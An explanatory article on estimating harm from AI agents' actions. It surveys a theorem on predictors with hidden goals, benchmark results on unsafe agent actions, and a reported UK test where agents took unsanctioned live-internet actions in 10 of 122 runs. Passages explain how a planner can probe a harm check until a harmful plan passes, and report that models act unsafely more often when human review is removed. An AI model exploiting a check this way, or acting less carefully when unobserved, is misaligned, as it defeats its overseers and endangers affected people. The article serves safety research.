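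Small rises can also accumulate. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the system releases 100 outputs, each of which raises the log-odds by 0.09. If the rises add up, the total is 9, enough to take the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.89 without the check blocking a single output. The 2026 paper therefore treats the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition that someone has to verify or assume, and suggests setting a risk budget for the outputs.

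### What the 2026 theorem covers

A predictor might acquire a goal and give false answers to further it. For instance, it could underestimate the harm from a series of outputs that together help it escape human control. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by never using the consequences of the predictor's answers as a training signal. The predictor instead learns to match a fixed target, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and data.

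Their theorem limits the probability that training nevertheless produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" means that using the predictor, with the check in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with always withholding. The bound is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The researchers group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

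The proof is a few lines of algebra, but its conclusion depends on the argument that C and R are small, since neither can be calculated in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical conversation turns each. If a random predictor had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each turn, and the errors were independent, the chance of it approving all 10,000 turns would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

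The paper stresses that this is an illustration and that its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors of a single network could easily have a common cause. For example, a predictor that wrongly treats agreeing with a distressed user as always harmless might approve all 10,000 turns. The probability of the disaster would then be close to the probability of that one error. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the training score. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors among many trained networks. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

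The theorem addresses hidden goals in the predictor, which are a serious concern but only one of the reasons a harm check might fail. It does not cover honest errors from missing data, because it measures danger by the same probabilities that the predictor is trained to match. Suppose nothing in the data reveals that a new cleaning fluid produces a toxic gas when heated. A perfectly trained predictor will assign a low probability of harm, and it will count as safe under the theorem even if using the fluid kills someone. The theorem also does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, data chosen to mislead it, or the safety of agents built around it.

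### Planners that learn the check's blind spots

A predictor with no goals may still have to assess plans from a planner that has goals. Bengio and colleagues ask how developers can make sure the planner hasn't learned to find loopholes in the harm estimate. A check that is accurate on ordinary plans may be much less accurate on the planner's plans, because the planner has selected them to pass the check.

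Suppose a check wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. If a planner submits 100 versions of a harmful plan, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes. Even without any intent to deceive, a program that keeps revising its plan until the check accepts it will have the same effect, and a planner trained with approval as a reward will learn which descriptions of a plan get low estimates.

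The forum post *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)* (Gregory, 2023) proposed that an AI system write out its reasoning as a graph. Other systems would add the expected consequences to the graph and then remove harmful steps. After a reader criticised the proposal, Gregory conceded that the AI might produce a harmful plan that passed every check, and that a system would be useless if all its plans were too dangerous to carry out.

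The argument that dangerous predictors are rare doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on training having no signal that leads towards the rare harmful pattern. A planner with access to the check's estimates has such a signal, and it can search for plans with lower estimates until it finds a harmful one that the check rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the check could detect and refuse unusual inputs, or reason for longer about a suspicious plan to correct its estimate. Both defences are plausible, but a planner with enough attempts could learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

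Limiting the attempts would help more directly. If the planner could submit only five versions, the chance that a harmful one passed would fall from 63% to about 5%. The check could also return only "yes" or "no", so that its answers wouldn't show which changes lowered the estimate. Developers could keep those answers out of the planner's training. After several rejections, the system should stop and call a person, who should see the rejected versions as well as the latest one. These limits would also give a planner that isn't trying to get around the check less information about how to make its plan safer.

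## How well present AI systems estimate harm

Most AI agents today would rely on a large language model to estimate the harm a planned action could cause. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can also operate software tools. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured parts of their ability to estimate harm. The best models usually act safely when the task can be done safely, but they are much less reliable when the only safe choice is not to do what the user asked. Their stated confidence is also a poor indicator of whether they are right.

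### Noticing what could go wrong

AURA-Eval, the test that varies reversibility separately from the intensity of harm, starts from 157 records of agents that encountered a danger during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Shang and colleagues cut each record off at a risky decision and had 20 models write the next thought and action. They also created variations by changing one feature at a time, which brought the test to 1,249 items. In one record, a user wants a computer to shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original and an intensive-care monitor in a variation.

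Some items come in pairs with the same goal. In one version, the agent can safely do what the user asked. In the other, every way of doing it causes the harm, so the agent has to ask, suggest something else or refuse.

| Share of unsafe actions | Safe way available | No safe way |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models (the most capable general ones) | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Open-weight models (anyone can download and run them) | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

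All 20 models did worse when there was no safe way to do the task. The frontier models rarely refused when there was a safe way, so they didn't get their low rates by refusing everything.

Agents most often acted unsafely by doing what the user asked without showing any awareness of the risk in their written reasoning. Awareness made unsafe actions less likely but didn't always prevent them. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, spelled out the harm that would follow, about half of its actions were still unsafe. A checker therefore can't assume that an agent that describes a danger will avoid it.

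Language models also did the grading, and they make mistakes. A panel of five models matched the human verdict of safe or unsafe on 79% of 84 actions that people had also labelled. The panel agreed with people 68% of the time on how well the reasoning recognised the risk, but people agreed with each other only 64% of the time. Grading errors probably don't explain the gaps in the table, which are large, but they may explain small differences between models.

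Wang and colleagues built a checker for agents whose memories may be wrong. Before the agent acts, a language model and a set of fixed rules list the facts on which the action depends, such as the recipient's current address. The models in AURA-Eval were not asked to list dangers. The researchers tested the checker on three kinds of unfamiliar material, with 160 actions each. The lists included 92% to 96% of the facts that mattered most, but harmful actions still went through in 8% to 15% of cases. This happened most often on the material with the least complete lists. A fact missing from the list is a small unlisted risk, because nothing prompts the checker to look it up.

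### Judging how bad it would be

An agent that estimates severity well should take more care when the possible harm is greater or a mistake is less likely to be caught. On AURA-Eval's items with no safe way to do the task, models acted unsafely most often after changes to oversight (60%, averaged over a selection of the models) and to scale, the number of people or things affected (57%). They did so less often after changes to the vulnerability of those affected (41%) and to the intensity of the harm (38%).

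Shang and colleagues also looked at cases in which an agent had acted safely in the original situation. When they removed the chance for anyone to review the action beforehand, the agent acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases (52%). When they changed the scale, it did so in 14 of 78 (18%). Some of these switches are due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently twice and the count includes only switches from safe to unsafe. But chance would also affect the 18% figure, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 52%.

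In one example, models at first held back from sharing customers' personal data outside the company, but went ahead once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. The data were the same, and the models had reason to be more careful because nobody could now stop a mistake. The user's approval may explain part of the change, although the customers hadn't approved anything.

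These results concern actions, so they can't distinguish an agent that misjudged the severity from one that judged it correctly and went ahead anyway. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared ratings of cybersecurity risks directly and found that language models generally rated them lower than human experts did. The gap was smaller for external threats, such as those from other companies. The experts may be wrong too, but a harm check that underestimates harm lets dangerous actions through.

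A program can use severity well if somebody supplies it as a number. Wang and colleagues varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and the stored facts the same, with 500 cases at each of three levels. Their checker verified the facts in none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. At the high level it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss had a harmful-action rate of 64%. The researchers set the losses themselves, so this doesn't show that a language model could have estimated them.

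These tests present physical danger only as text. Thirty of AURA-Eval's original records involve connected devices, and in one smart-home example the agent has to switch devices off but leave the refrigerator and security camera on. No model had to estimate the likelihood of an injury. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well models would estimate harm from a gas compressor, where even specialists disagree about what a blast does to a person.

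### A label instead of a probability

Many proposed safety checks return a verdict but no number. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested such checks, called guardrails, on agents that operate a desktop computer. A guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the next proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The researchers compared these labels with human labels for 324 actions, 58 of which came from tasks where they had added something the agent must not damage or disclose.

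| Guardrail | Correct, all 324 actions | Correct, the 58 with added hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 43.1% |
| DeAction (a specialised guardrail, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 58% | 46.5% |

People had labelled 31 of the 58 actions as allowed, so a guardrail that allowed everything would have been right 53% of the time. Only one of the four guardrails did better. DeAction had scored 84% on the test its developers published with it, so a guardrail's score on one set of actions may be a poor guide to its score on another.

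The researchers then had an agent carry out 45 complete tasks with added hazards. In one, the user wants to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history the agent should keep. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guardrail stopped the other two. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that was safe without it.

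With the ventilation fault included, the probability of a death from restarting the compressor is 0.0000455 without a purge and 0.00000455 with one. Only the purged restart meets the owner's cap of 0.00001. A guardrail that labels both restarts "unsafe", or both "allowed", can't help anyone choose between them. Nobody can multiply a label by a cost or add it up over a year of restarts. The owner also can't tighten the threshold without building a new guardrail, because the threshold is implicit in the definition of "unsafe".

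Labels are also harder to interpret when unsafe actions are rare. In OSGuard's collection, 128 of the 324 actions are unsafe. Gemini's published scores imply that it caught about 69% of these and raised false alarms on about 9% of the rest. At those rates, if only one action in 100 were unsafe, only about one alarm in 14 would be correct. Gemini raised no false alarms on 49 steps from ordinary tasks, but that is too few steps to rule out a false-alarm rate of 6%. If each alarm came with a probability, an operator could at least deal with the most likely dangers first.

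### Probabilities from experts and from a language model

SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a method for estimating the damage from people who misuse AI in cyberattacks. This is a different problem from judging an agent's own next action, but the estimate has the same parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

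1. Choose the scenarios. In cybersecurity, their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations, from which analysts select a small representative set.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, such as a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.
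6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The factors multiply:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) is itself a chain of steps, and experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded.

For every factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between them. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, the program fits a curve to these answers. If the curve runs from a to b and peaks at m, its mean is

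mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With a = 10, m = 40 and b = 200, the mean is about 62, well above the best guess of 40, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it. In each run of the simulation, all the figures come from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. This preserves the kind of correlation that raises the mean of a product.

The method leaves out unlisted risks. An OR gate can include a "leak", an extra probability for routes that nobody has modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If an attacker has two listed ways into a network, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. A leak of 5% would raise it to 23%. The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Murray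 and colleagues expect the method to understate the total when a few extreme losses dominate, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, the researchers approached 43 human experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates in the roles of five security specialists with different backgrounds.

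The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. Errors like these compound when the factors are multiplied. If all three quantities were 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 of the experts' figure (0.3³). In the comparison itself, the experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

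The language model's probabilities closely matched those of the nine people, but there was limited room to disagree, because the model started from the baseline figures for the same scenario and a probability can't rise above 1. The match also doesn't prove that either set of estimates is accurate, since no record of outcomes exists yet to check them against. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

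The language model's ranges were also too uniform. In a few scenarios, its estimates implied that the AI systems of the time reduced the risk, which it explained by saying that the tools would hinder a skilled attacker. But it also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, and this alone lowers the mean. If the range in the earlier example shrank from 10–200 to 30–50, with the best guess still at 40, the mean would fall from 62 to 40. A control system that did this to a blast estimate would remove the rare disasters from its expected loss without changing its best guess.

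The language model also gave some inconsistent answers. It sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though that system could also solve all the easier ones. People made similar mistakes. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

A person who reviews an AI system's estimates may approve them without scrutiny. To test for this, SaferAI sent an expert reviewer 12 probabilities after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the test is easy to run, and a gas plant could use it regularly on its own staff.

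### Knowing when the estimate is poor

An agent's poor estimates would do less damage if it could identify them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 papers and argues that most methods for quantifying uncertainty were designed for a single question with a single answer. An agent has more sources of uncertainty. A tool may return a wrong result, the environment may change between steps, and each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. If the compressor's gas sensor is faulty, the agent can't discover this by examining its own reasoning.

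Good confidence at each step also doesn't add up to good confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent carries out ten steps, says that it is 90% sure of each, and is right about each 90% of the time. Its chance of getting all ten right depends on how the errors fall:

| How the errors fall | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 35% |
| Always together, in the same runs | 90% |
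| Never two in the same run | 0% |

The agent is perfectly calibrated at every step in all three cases. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs are related, so multiplying the confidence levels for each step may give the wrong answer.

They measured calibration for four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the forecasts into groups with similar stated confidence and averages the gaps:

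error = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

Lin and colleagues calculate this separately at several points along the task, because a pooled figure can hide errors that cancel. If agents always say 70% but are right 85% of the time early in a task and 55% of the time late in it, the error at each stage is 0.15, yet the pooled error is zero when there are equal numbers of early and late forecasts. In their experiments, pooling hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Late overconfidence is especially dangerous in a task like the restart, where the agent reads gauges first and starts the machine last.

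Developers can correct an AI system's stated confidence if they have enough past cases with known outcomes. Wang and colleagues did this for stored facts, using features such as a fact's age, its source and whether other facts contradict it.

| Measure (lower is better) | Raw confidence | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.319 | 0.082 |
| Brier score | 0.319 | 0.209 |
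| Logarithmic score | 4.401 | 0.588 |

A forecaster who claimed to be 99.9999% sure every time and was wrong 32% of the time would get almost exactly these three raw scores. If that is roughly what happened, giving every fact a 32% chance of being wrong would produce a Brier score of 0.217 and a logarithmic score of 0.626. The correction therefore removed most of the overconfidence but added only a little ability to tell correct facts from incorrect ones.

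An agent can also express doubt by stopping. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks whose instructions left out something important. A language model simulated the tools, which included bank accounts, health records, door locks and traffic controls. The instructions didn't mention quitting in one condition, allowed it in another, and in the third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

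| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, told when to quit | Tasks it quit when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the explicit instruction, which takes a minute to write, raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Giving the models permission to quit, but no explicit instruction, raised safety by 0.17.

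It is less clear whether the agents knew when a task was beyond their ability. Claude 4 Sonnet's helpfulness hardly changed when it abandoned nearly three quarters of its tasks, which suggests that it had been doing few of them properly. Every task contained a trap, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would abandon harmless work. The same instruction also led to quit rates from 0% to 72% across agents, so it doesn't set a common threshold of risk. Taken literally, it would forbid even a purged restart.

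### Ten runs out of 122

Evaluators can also judge agents by their actions rather than their statements. In July 2026, agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the exercise involved seven models and two simulated company networks, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests. The institute's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

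The observed rate is p = 10/122, or 8%. One standard formula for a 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 122 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 4.5% to 14%. A proper statement of the result would be "In tests of seven models on two hacking challenges, with the developers' filters off, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%, 95% interval 4.5% to 14%)."

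The interval assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when the same few models repeat the same challenges. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 18%. The average also combines models that behaved very differently. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none, but if the runs were evenly divided, each model had only about 17, too few to rule out a rate of up to 16% at 95% confidence.

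The 8% is a rate of unsanctioned action, not of harm. If none of the 122 runs caused harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm in this test is 2.4%. This bound applies only to harm somebody would have noticed.

Nor is 8% the rate for ordinary use. It is a conditional probability, given a hacking task, internet access and no filters. To get from there to the risk in an ordinary session, an analyst needs at least two more factors:

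P(session has such a task and access) × P(unsanctioned action | task, access, no filters) × P(filters fail to stop it | attempt)

Suppose one session in 1,000 has such a task and the filters miss one attempt in ten. The estimated rate is then 0.001 × 0.08 × 0.1, or 8 in a million sessions. The first and last figures are invented, and the test provides no evidence about either. The true rate could be higher, because an agent with a different kind of task might take unsanctioned action in ways the test never tried. Removing the filters helps show what a model might do if they failed, but estimating the rate in ordinary use requires ordinary sessions with the filters on. If 10,000 such sessions contained no unsanctioned action, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.03% per session.
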